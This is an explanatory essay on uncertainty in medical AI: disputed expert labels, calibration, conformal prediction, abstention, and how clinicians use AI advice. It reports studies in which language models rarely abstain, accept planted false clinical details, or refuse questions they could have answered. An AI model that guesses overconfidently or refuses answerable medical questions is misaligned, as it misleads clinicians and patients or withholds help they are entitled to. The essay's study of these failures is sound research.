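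The managers also doubted the hospital's own labels. When they viewed one of the tumour outlines that a senior neuroradiologist had drawn for the pilot, they found patchy areas and described several other ways they would have drawn it. One manager said that the outline met the department's protocol but that perhaps the protocol wasn't good. Another, who was testing a tool that estimates a child's age from bones in the hand, admitted to having no idea how good the department's experts were.

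The managers still went ahead with three of the tools. One manager considered the existing way of measuring brain tumours so bad that almost anything would be an improvement. A chest X-ray tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the images, so its false alarms did little harm. The two breast cancer tools stalled, although their developers had used biopsies or a year of follow-up as labels, which were better than the labels behind the other three. The hospital's own tests of these two relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion, and when the radiologist and the tool disagreed, the managers often couldn't tell which was wrong.

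Weak labels may not explain all the failures. The hospital's scanners and patients could have differed from the developers'. Five tools from 2019 also can't show how common the problem is today. But the managers' choices were sensible. A tool with poor labels can be worth using if the current method is worse or the tool's mistakes are easy to catch.

### Answer keys for language models

Written medical advice is harder to mark than a diagnosis, and doctors often disagree about it. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, has doctors judge whether a model's reply meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases that at least two doctors had judged, and found that the doctors disagreed on 22.5%. Differences in strictness between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements.

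The odds that doctors disagreed were about two and a half times higher when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because doctors agree that someone replying to an unanswerable question should admit the doubt. Clearer questions could reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

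A model's benchmark score can also depend on which doctor's reading of the rules one accepts. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests models on the kind of cancer treatment advice that specialists give after studying a tumour's genes. In a sample of 50 cases, one oncologist matched the answer key on all 50 and another on 34, so a model that reasoned exactly like the second oncologist would score 68% on this sample. The answer key marked ten cases as having too little information, and the second oncologist agreed on only one. The researchers suggest that this oncologist may have followed preferred clinical practice instead of the test's strict definitions.

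One older type of exam, the *script concordance test*, gives partial credit for answers that fewer experts chose. It describes a patient, adds a new finding and asks whether the finding makes a diagnosis more or less likely. If six of ten experts answer "more likely", three "no change" and one "less likely", those answers usually earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* collected 750 such questions. The best of four models from 2024 scored 64% on them, below senior trainees and fully qualified doctors. *Medmarks* (2026), a larger collection of medical tests, includes these questions and keeps the partial credit. *ER-Reason* (2025) uses similar questions about emergency patients, but a third doctor settles any disagreement between the first two, and the settled answer becomes the standard.

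Developers increasingly use language models for marking as well, and judge them by how often they agree with doctors. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), doctors agreed with one another between 67% and 95% of the time, depending on the task. The best model matched or beat that level on three of five tasks. On the task where doctors agreed least, 68% agreement was enough to do so, a much easier target than 95%.

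Some answer keys contain plain errors, which there is no reason to preserve as minority opinions. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a corrected test of medical score calculations, where doctors can work out the right answer. Four leading models scored between 63% and 69% against the original labels and substantially higher against the corrected ones.

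### Putting the disagreement back

The simplest remedy is to keep every reader's label. For the 100 skin lesions, a developer could store the six-to-four votes and train the model to report them. Patients would then see the minority's view and the size of the majority, and could learn that a second opinion might well differ. The votes can't show whether the six are right. Collecting ten opinions on one lesion also takes time that specialists could have spent labelling ten lesions.

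A compromise is to collect several opinions, agree on a label and keep the votes alongside it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) does this with doctors' marks for written answers. Recording who gave each opinion also helps. For *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), researchers wanted to compare models with individual dermatologists, but had to reconstruct each person's diagnoses from a public dataset. This left 78 of 318 suitable cases, and the dermatologists had been less confident about these than about the rest.

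When each diagnosis is recorded with the reader's name, researchers can model each reader separately. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate doctors' error rates from their pattern of answers, even when the correct answers are unknown. If one pathologist diagnoses invasive melanoma far more often than colleagues looking at the same slides, the method can give that pathologist's melanoma diagnoses less weight, whereas a simple vote ignores such differences. But the standard version assumes that doctors make their mistakes independently. If all ten learned the same mistaken rule, the method will treat their agreement as strong evidence, much as Warner's heart program could count overlapping findings twice.

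Outcome data record what happened to the patient, which expert opinions leave out. Researchers can check whether a transplanted kidney still works after five years, whatever Banff category it received. One manager in the study by Lebovitz and her colleagues made a similar point about breast cancer, where it takes at least a year to find out whether a clear result was wrong. Patients who never return are a problem because they may have recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or become worse and gone elsewhere.

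Treatment also changes the outcome. If doctors treat every kidney that appears to be under attack and most of the kidneys survive, the treatment may have worked or some of the diagnoses may have been wrong. Once a surgeon removes an early melanoma, nobody can find out whether it would have spread.

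## How machine-learning systems estimate their own uncertainty

A reference label gives one answer for each case, but most models trained on such labels calculate a number for every possible answer. The software around the model may then hide these numbers. *Uncertainty vs. Certainty* (Baggett, 2025) gives the example of a tool that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and reports "positive" or "negative" without showing how close the score came to the cutoff. If the cutoff is 50, a patient who scores 51 gets the same result as one who scores 99.

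A model's confidence score helps a doctor only if a higher score means the model is more likely to be right. Engineers can check whether it does and correct misleading scores. They can also use the scores to produce a short list of diagnoses or to decide which cases the model should leave to a person.

### Noise and gaps

Engineers usually divide a model's uncertainty by its cause. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The Code & Cure podcast episode *Good Medicine Starts With Saying I Don’t Know* explains the difference with photographs of dice. If the photograph is badly blurred, nobody can read the number, however many dice the model has seen. If the photograph is sharp but the die has unfamiliar symbols, the model fails because it hasn't seen such dice in training, and more examples would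 help.

One way to tell the two apart is to train several models and compare their answers. Suppose two models each give a woman a 50% chance of arteritis. They agree that her findings don't settle the question. For a man at the same clinic, one model gives 10% and the other 90%. The average is again 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data included too few patients like him. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, where p is the probability each model gives, the variance (a standard measure of uncertainty) splits into two parts:

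total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across the models

The average is the aleatoric part and the variance across models is the epistemic part. The woman's sum is 0.25 + 0, and the man's is 0.09 + 0.16. Both total 0.25, but all of her uncertainty is aleatoric, while most of his is epistemic.

Training many large models to compare their predictions takes a lot of computation. *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* (Fan, 2025) describes a method that needs less, running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Neither method catches an error that all the versions share, such as one they learned from mistaken labels.

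### How the engineers' kinds differ from the doctors'

Statisticians use the same two words for what Han and his colleagues call probability and ambiguity. But engineers often classify a clinical situation differently than a doctor would.

| Situation | Usual engineering category | What might remove the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict whether a patient will lose her sight | Aleatoric | Waiting to see |
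| A blood test result is missing from her record | Aleatoric | Doing the test |
| The training data included few patients over 80 | Epistemic | More cases of that kind |
| Two specialists disagree about her diagnosis | Aleatoric, as noise in the labels | A discussion, another test or an agreed definition |

A missing blood test is the case that matters most in practice. Code & Cure's hosts treat missing results as aleatoric uncertainty, and *Decoding uncertainty for clinical decision-making* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Pederzanil and Laviola, 2025) puts incomplete records in the same category. This makes sense to an engineer because more training data would not fill the gap in this patient's record, and engineers often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible for the same reason. Alli and colleagues would call the missing result reducible, since someone can take a blood sample. A doctor who reads "mostly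 aleatoric" as "nothing more to be done" might skip the test that would help.

Disagreement between experts fits engineers' categories of uncertainty even less well. Fan tries to match the kinds of uncertainty in Han's scheme to the kinds that engineers estimate, and gives radiologists who read the same image differently as an example of ambiguity. But the matched list replaces ambiguity with *distributional* uncertainty, which arises when a patient is unlike those in the training data. A model should detect such patients, but that won't reveal whether two radiologists would disagree about an ordinary one. Treating their disagreement as noise also assumes that one of them has misread the image, which may not be true if the disease has no agreed definition.

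### Calibration

To check calibration, a developer takes patients who were not in the training data and groups them by the probability the model gave them. Suppose the model gave 200 patients about a 90% chance of having a disease, and 150 of them have it. The true frequency is 75%, so the model is overconfident. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* cites research by Guo and colleagues showing that modern neural networks are systematically overconfident. This affects any rule that relies on a network's confidence, unless someone corrects the overconfidence.

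A common correction is *temperature scaling*, which moves every probability towards the middle by the same rule. With two possible answers and a "temperature" of 2, the rule takes the square root of the odds. A probability of 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes 91% (about 10 to 1), and 80% becomes 67%. The developer chooses the temperature that makes the probabilities best match the observed frequencies in a separate set of patients. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, so the model makes as many mistakes as before but assigns them lower probabilities.

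Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If a program had given every patient in van der Geest and colleagues' pooled studies a 30% chance of arteritis, the group's average, it would have been perfectly calibrated but given their doctors no new information. The same program would have been badly calibrated in an emergency department where only 10% of such patients have arteritis.

A good overall match between predicted and actual risk can hide errors in both directions. If a model gives everyone a 20% risk, but the true figure is 10% for men and 30% for women, the model will look well calibrated in a clinic with equal numbers of each. A developer can find this error by checking men and women separately, but only if the records include each patient's sex and cover enough men and women.

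### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a list of diagnoses instead of a single probability, and promises that the list will contain the right one a chosen share of the time. Suppose a headache clinic wants its lists to be right for 90% of patients. It has records of 99 past patients with known diagnoses, none of whom the developer used for training. The method then has three steps:

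1. Score each of the 99 patients by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and return all those at or below the cutoff. Here that means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

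If the model gives the 85-year-old a 45% chance of arteritis, 30% of migraine, 15% of a tension headache and small chances of other causes, her list contains arteritis and migraine. A patient with a clearer case gets a list with only one diagnosis, so a longer list indicates more uncertainty.

The 90% guarantee comes from ranking the scores. The new patient's score for the correct diagnosis joins the 99 old scores, making 100. If this patient comes from the same population as the others, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. Ninety of those ranks are at or below the cutoff, so the list has a 90% chance of containing the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, because a worse model produces longer lists.

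*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical questions. A very small language model answered 26% of the questions correctly, and its lists averaged 4.4 answers. A larger model from the same family, with worked examples in its instructions, answered 64% correctly, and its lists averaged 2.5 answers.

### Who the 90% leaves out

The guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose four fifths of the clinic's patients have common conditions, and their lists include the right disease 95% of the time. The other fifth are older people with several illnesses, and their lists include it 70% of the time. The clinic still reaches its 90% target, since 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90. The developer can truthfully advertise 90% even though three in ten of the older patients get a list that omits their disease.

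The clinic could calculate a separate cutoff for older patients, but it would need enough past cases from that group alone. It could do this only for groups identified in its records. The method gives no such guarantee for the 85-year-old as an individual.

The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the old ones. If a neighbouring geriatric unit closes and the clinic's share of older patients rises from a fifth to half, the share of correct lists falls to 82.5%, even though the model performs as well as before within each group. A new scanner or a new disease could lower it further. The lists would look no different, so somebody has to keep checking them against confirmed diagnoses, which can take months to arrive, and update the cutoff.

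Even with a stable population, the true coverage of a cutoff based on only 99 cases varies with which patients were sampled, typically falling within about 3 percentage points of 90%. Coverage also refers only to whether the list contains the reference label, so any dispute about that label applies to the list too.

### When a model declines to answer

A model can also withhold a prediction. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections, but it was slow to reach medicine. *Second opinion needed* argued in 2021 that medical models should be able to say "I don't know", and pointed out that four of the most cited models published since 2016 had no way to do so.

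The rule for when a model should decline to answer resembles a treatment threshold. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as the delay and work of referring the case to a doctor, the model should refer the case whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. This works only if the estimate of that chance is reliable.

Suppose a model would make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, but gives no answer in the 200 cases where its estimated uncertainty is highest. If those 200 include 60 of the errors, 40 remain among the other 800, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Leaving out 200 cases at random would remove only about 20 errors, and the error rate would stay at about 10%. Any method for choosing which cases to leave out should therefore do better than random selection.

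*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on tasks such as choosing diagnostic codes from doctors' notes. The system was meant to pass its most uncertain cases to clinicians. On some sets of texts, the methods did no better than choosing cases at random. A hospital using such a system would give its staff extra work without improving the remaining answers.

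The 5% error rate in the example also leaves out the 200 refused cases, which doctors still have to answer. These cases are probably harder than average for doctors too. If the doctors get 25% of them wrong, that adds 50 errors to the model's 40, and the total of 90 is slightly better than the original 100. If they get 35% wrong, the total is 110, and patients would have been better off if the model had answered every case. If a developer reports only the model's error rate on the cases it answered, both outcomes can look like a success.

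A hospital that expects to cut its doctors' work by four fifths may save less time than that, because the remaining cases are the harder ones and may each take much longer.

### Withholding poor predictions

A program can also withhold its prediction and leave the case with the same clinician. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested this with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a hospital in Boston. One model predicted on arrival whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A separate program, the auditor, screened these predictions and hid those that were likely to be wrong or very uncertain.

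The researchers partly simulated the clinicians. They took the original decisions from the records, but used rules to decide when a clinician would have changed a decision after seeing a prediction. Under these rules, clinicians always accepted a warning about a patient who, for example, was elderly or took many medicines. They accepted one in five warnings about patients without such risk factors, and ignored any prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought.

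The table gives the chance that each approach ranks a patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover three versions of the auditor.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Poor predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |
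| Arrival, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Arrival, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |

At discharge, the clinicians did better than the model. Seeing all its predictions lowered their performance to about the model's level. Withholding the poor predictions prevented most or all of that decline, though the Boston clinicians would still have done better with no model at all. On arrival, the model did better than the clinicians, and withholding predictions removed most of the modest benefit of showing them. The loss was larger with an artificial model that the researchers set up to be right 95% of the time. On arrival at Vanderbilt, clinicians who saw all the artificial model's predictions scored 0.941, compared with 0.842 at best when the auditor hid some.

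A hospital needs to know whether its clinicians or its model are better at a task before it decides to hide the model's predictions. As models improve, hiding them will probably make sense for fewer tasks.

The comparison may be unfair to the clinicians who assessed patients on arrival. If a nurse marked a patient as urgent and fast treatment then kept that patient out of intensive care, the records would count the nurse's correct decision as a false alarm. The simulation also can't show how people would interpret a missing prediction. A clinician who sees no warning may assume the patient is at low risk, even though the program has withheld its prediction. Brown and colleagues worry that users who learn the program hides its weak predictions may trust the remaining ones too much.

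### How sure is a language model?

A language model writes text, so it doesn't automatically give each diagnosis a single confidence score. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three common ways to get one. The user can ask the model how confident it is, read the probabilities it calculates for each word, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

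The confidence figure a model states is generated text, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it often doesn't match the model's accuracy. Developers can still check it against the facts and correct it, like any other probability. Word probabilities are a less direct measure because they depend on phrasing as well as on the diagnosis. For example, a model may divide probability between "giant cell arteritis" and "temporal arteritis", two names for the same disease.

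Repeated questions avoid that problem if somebody groups the answers by meaning. Suppose that seven of ten answers amount to arteritis, two to migraine and one to a tension headache. *Semantic entropy* summarises the spread of these groups in one number:

entropy = −(sum of each share × its logarithm)

With base-2 logarithms, this gives 0 if all ten answers agree and about 1.16 if they split seven, two and one. Higher numbers mean more uncertainty. But agreement shows only that the model is consistent, and a model that has learned something false may repeat it ten times. The title of an October 2026 paper, *Unanimously Wrong*, refers to this danger, and its subtitle proposes using how the agreement formed to decide when to abstain.

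### Tests of models that should have refused

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether language models would decline medical questions they could not answer. The researchers removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain", with a warning about the clinical consequences. The leading models they tested rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the possible answers.

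Ordinary exams may have encouraged models to guess rather than abstain. A model that guesses at random on questions with five options gets a fifth of them right on average, while a model that abstains usually gets no marks. A developer who trains models to score well on such exams has no reason to teach them to abstain.

Machcha and her colleagues found that even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Larger models and more elaborate instructions helped little. Giving the models an explicit option to abstain helped most, but the results depended heavily on the details. One mid-sized model refused 22% of questions when it had the option, and its accuracy fell from 48% to 37%, so it was probably refusing some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. With worked examples in its instructions, the same model refused only 1.3%.

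A model can sometimes give a result even when information is missing. If a patient's known findings already put her above the cutoff of a points score, and the missing item can only add points, that item can't change the result. A model that requires it anyway delays her care unnecessarily.

Several earlier tests found similar overconfidence. In one, described in NEJM Clinician, researchers planted invented clinical details in 300 written cases. Monnerat's *Can AI Say "I Don't Know" in Clinical Medicine?* reports that language models accepted the false detail 50 to 82% of the time. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a study of 29 cases in which models were good at the final diagnosis but persistently weaker at building and maintaining a broad list of alternatives, which doctors usually use to keep other diagnoses in mind.

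Scores like these go out of date quickly. In a radiology test reported by The Decoder, radiologists got 83% of cases right, while the best model in the test's first version got about 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken trainee radiologists. But many open and specialised medical models still attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Developers have since released much stronger models. Higher accuracy leaves fewer cases that a model should decline, but doesn't by itself make the model better at identifying them.

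### Teaching a model what is missing

Zhou and colleagues tried to train this skill directly. Their model, ConfiDx, reads a hospital note, gives a diagnosis, states whether the note contains enough evidence for it, and names whatever is missing. They define a diagnosis as uncertain when there is too little evidence to meet the official criteria for the disease.

The researchers started with notes from a Boston hospital covering 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. AI programs marked the evidence for each diagnosis, and medical experts checked the work. The researchers then masked some of the evidence in half of the 24,367 notes. They trained four openly available language models on most of the notes and tested them on 4,874 others.

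In one test note, the patient had acute liver failure, but the line ruling out earlier cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) was missing. The original version of one model diagnosed a severe build-up of acid in the blood and rated the information sufficient. After training, the model diagnosed acute liver failure and flagged the missing evidence about cirrhosis. A doctor could then check the patient's history for cirrhosis.

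Before training, the best of the four models spotted 5.7% of the incomplete notes. After training, the models spotted 59 to 66%. Judging from the published scores, about three quarters of the notes flagged by the best version were incomplete. Half of the test notes were incomplete, so random flags would have been right half the time. The models did worse on six diseases left out of their training, where they spotted 47% of the incomplete notes, and on notes from a hospital in Minnesota, where they spotted 50%.

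The models were much better at detecting that something was missing than at identifying what it was. They correctly identified only 21 to 25% of the missing items. A warning that a note is incomplete has some value, but in most cases a doctor would still have to work out what is missing.

Zhou and colleagues compared ConfiDx with five large commercial and open models, including OpenAI's o1. They gave each model the diagnosis and the official criteria, and asked whether a published case report contained enough evidence. The large models were right 45 to 65% of the time, and the versions of ConfiDx 80 to 90%. There were only 20 reports, so each one counted for 5 percentage points. Today's models might do much better, since the task is largely working through a checklist.

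A harder limitation is how the researchers defined uncertainty. They left out diseases without clear diagnostic criteria, so they could not test the uncertainty that arises when specialists dispute what a disease is. Every "uncertain" note also had a known diagnosis, because the missing evidence had been there before they masked it. In an ordinary clinic, a doctor may have left out a finding because it was normal, nobody did the test, or the patient didn't mention it. A model trained on masked notes may not be able to distinguish these reasons.

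Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) write in a commentary, *The value of doubt*, that the approach helps doctors recognise and explain uncertainty. That is plausible, but the ConfiDx study did not test it. Doctors graded the system's explanations, and none used it to treat a patient.

### From a score to a duty

In May 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published "Can AI Say 'I Don't Know'?" by Andrea Sikora, Leo Celi and Raja-Elie Abdulnour. According to a summary in CancerConnect, *When AI Can't Say "I Don't Know"*, they want medical AI to flag missing or conflicting information, admit when a question is outside its area, offer more than one explanation or plan when there is no clear answer, and ask for human review when it is not confident. Hospitals could record how often a system expresses doubt and compare this with its accuracy and with patient outcomes.

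That comparison would catch systems that never flag uncertainty, and so give no warning of their errors, as well as systems that flag it so often that users can't tell which warnings matter. Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, adds that hospitals should decide who reviews the flagged answers and how quickly. Without a named reviewer and a deadline, a patient may have to wait until morning when a model correctly withholds an answer at midnight.

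The ideas of Sikora and her co-authors could become part of the rules for approving medical AI, and Monnerat asks whether regulators should require tests of how systems behave when uncertain. Existing laws come close to requiring such tests. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to state a system's accuracy in its instructions and to help users interpret its output. By late 2026, these duties had not taken effect for medical devices. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

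Neither law expressly requires software to state how uncertain it is about each patient, though a regulator might ask for this when reviewing a particular product. An accuracy figure in the instructions is an average, so, like the headache clinic's 90%, it can hide differences between groups.

### More than better estimates?

In *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine*, Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) treat uncertainty as more than an engineering problem. They describe it as an inherent part of knowledge and call for the acceptance of "controlled ambiguity". They propose Bayesian inference, ensembles of models, semantic entropy, calibration, uncertainty maps and combined confidence scores. These may all be useful, but they are ways of measuring uncertainty better, and engineers with no philosophical view of uncertainty would propose most of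 them too.

MIT News reported in March 2026 on a framework for "humble" AI from an international group that includes Celi. According to Medical Economics (2026), the group turns humility into an "Epistemic Virtue Score". This score has to pass the same tests as any other confidence score, including a check of whether the model is wrong more often when the score indicates caution.

Besides giving a score, the framework's system is supposed to prompt the doctor to collect more information when a diagnosis is uncertain. Fan similarly wants models to show the source of their uncertainty, which a single percentage doesn't do, even if it is well calibrated. A surgeon could then, for example, repeat the scan if the image was poor, or ask a colleague who has seen more of these patients if the training data included too few similar ones.

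These proposals mostly concern facts that somebody could find out. CancerConnect's summary also lists differences in people's goals and values among the uncertainties doctors face. Of the four behaviours it recommends, only offering more than one plan obviously allows for those differences. For the 85-year-old, a model could set out one plan that starts steroids today and another that waits for a scan. Somebody would still have to ask her which risk she would rather take.

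## What clinicians do with a machine's advice and its stated confidence

A model can output a confidence level with its advice, but a clinician still has to decide what to do with both. Researchers have studied that decision by watching clinicians at work and by giving them written cases with and without a machine's help.

### Three radiology departments

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each of three departments had its own AI tool. One marked possible nodules on lung scans, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray to help doctors decide whether to give growth hormone. The radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at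 the tool's answer. The tools' answers came without reasons, and in all three departments they differed from the radiologist's opinion more often than not.

The lung specialists investigated these disagreements. When the tool circled a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One of them found three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another recognised two marks as bits of bone. This took time, but the tool sometimes found a real nodule they had missed, and they felt surer of their final answer even when they overruled the tool.

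The breast specialists mostly ignored their tool. Each saw more than 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes for each patient, and the tool marked a lot of tissue that they had already judged normal. A radiologist who was worried about an area also felt unable to call off a biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked that area. In one case, a radiologist had asked a woman to come back for more images of an area that the tool hadn't marked, and the colleague who read the new images judged it harmless. The tool may have been right not to mark the area, but only years of follow-up could show that.

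Nobody could say how the tool arrived at its bone-age estimates, even though bone age looked like the easiest task. Radiologists compare the X-ray with textbook pictures of hands at one-year intervals, but the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, saw that the tool put it close to 10, checked the X-ray against the book again, and kept her answer. Existing software could have highlighted the bones that most affected the tool's estimate, but the hospital had not installed it.

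Lebovitz and colleagues write that the breast and bone-age specialists either ignored the tools or accepted their answers without much thought. Nearly all their detailed examples show specialists ignoring the tools, so the study is better evidence of that than of over-reliance.

In all three departments the tools initially made radiologists less certain. "Maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages," one said. Lebovitz and her co-authors blame the tools' lack of explanations, which surely contributed. But a radiologist who reads alone may never learn that a competent colleague would have given a different age, so some of the new doubt may have been warranted. The lung specialists could act on their doubt because a scan has many slices to check, while a single X-ray of a hand leaves little more to examine.

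The study didn't measure whether any of this made diagnoses more accurate. The breast specialists may have been right to ignore a tool that marked so much normal tissue. Software that reduces the amount of reading, as in the Swedish screening trial, may suit such a busy department better.

### A risk score and a telephone call

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can destroy organs within hours. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a deep-learning system called Sepsis Watch estimates which emergency patients are about to develop it. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how the hospital built and introduced the system in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Most of them worked on Sepsis Watch, but they also drew on interviews and observation by Madeleine Clare Elish, an independently funded anthropologist.

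No single test confirms sepsis, its several definitions identify different patients, and experts who review the same cases often disagree. The team had to choose a definition before it could train a model. One emergency doctor told Elish (*The Stakes of Uncertainty*, 2018) that sepsis isn't like a broken bone on an X-ray and that "I just know" isn't good enough as a diagnostic tool.

The system calculates a score every hour, and a patient who scores above 60% appears in red on a tablet computer. At that cut-off, only about 20% of the flagged patients had sepsis. If the score were a calibrated probability, at least 60% of them should have had it. Unless the two figures count sepsis differently, the score is useful for deciding whom to check first but overstates a flagged patient's chance of having sepsis.

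Checking five patients to find one with sepsis may be well worth it if staff keep checking. An earlier warning system at Duke had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of all its pop-ups. So the Sepsis Watch team gave the tablet to specialist nurses, who phoned the emergency doctor about each flagged patient. The doctor decided whether to treat for sepsis, and the nurse tracked whether the patient got each part of the treatment. Local clinicians thought most failures came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. If they were right, the tracking could help patients even if the prediction added little.

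The doctors never saw the app. They received a spoken warning by phone, after the percentage had been turned into a colour, and they wanted to know the reason for it. *Wired*'s *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes the nurse Dina Sarro on being asked why the system had flagged someone: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

The nurses worked around this in ways the designers had not planned. They began reading the patient's chart before calling a doctor, so they could present a clinical case instead of a score. According to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, they also called when a doctor was likely to be receptive, and discussed several patients in one call to avoid repeated interruptions. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work", which included managing the awkwardness of a nurse telling a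 doctor whom to worry about. They argue that such work often goes unseen and undervalued. A hospital that buys a similar system and budgets only for the software may get much worse results.

Sendak and colleagues thought that staff may have believed the model too readily at first and adjusted with experience. That is encouraging, but their evidence is observation and patterns of use, and they don't report how often anyone was right.

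Sepsis alerts elsewhere remain controversial. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, later evaluations found that a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic was much less accurate than its marketing had suggested. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes. Both could be true, since a mediocre alert can still prompt a nurse to look at a patient sooner. The report also says that nurses in California and New York City demonstrated against untested tools in short-staffed hospitals.

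Another early-warning system, CONCERN, uses records of how often nurses check on a patient and add notes beyond the routine, because they do more of both when they are worried. These signs of worry were already in the records, but nobody had added them up and shown them to the doctors. Rossetti (2026) presents CONCERN as a way of building clinicians' expertise into a model. In a randomised trial published in 2025, covering about 60,000 hospital stays, patients on wards that used the system had roughly a third lower risk of dying.

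### The same kind of help, two different results

Experiments can measure what fieldwork can't, because researchers know the right answers to their cases. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, which randomly assigned 60 Pakistani doctors to two groups. Both groups could use ordinary resources, and one could also use the language model GPT-4o. The doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Experts marked the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, and their next steps.

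Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and the others 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

An earlier American trial had found almost no benefit. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors similar tasks. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 92%.

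All the participants in Qazi's trial had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to spot its mistakes. Qazi's team takes the result as support for such training, but because both groups had it, the trial can't show how much difference it made. The Pakistani doctors without the model also scored far lower than their American counterparts, so they had more room to improve, and the model was newer. A trial that gave everyone the model but trained only half of them would measure the training's effect.

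The kind of task may also matter. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 doctors on patient management decisions, such as weighing treatments and tests. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

In Lahore, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than doctors using it, and it also did better alone in the American diagnostic trial. Some doctors must have rejected good advice or failed to get it from the model. Yet the doctors beat the model in 31% of cases, according to CW Pakistan's *LUMS Faculty Research On AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis Published In Nature Health Journal* (2026). Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to miss.

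The 31% shows that the model was not always better, but it's hard to know how much of that was luck. If two equally good doctors took the same six cases, each would beat the other on some of them by chance. The figure would be useful to a hospital only if doctors could tell which cases belonged to the 31% before knowing the answer.

### When the advice is wrong

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know that the advice is bad. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which AI-trained doctors could choose whether to use a model's advice. One group's advice was error-free, and the other's contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. The doctors given the flawed advice were about 73% accurate, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Their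 training evidently did not fully protect them. However, the trial included more errors than a good model would make, and doctors who see fewer errors may behave differently, perhaps by checking even less.

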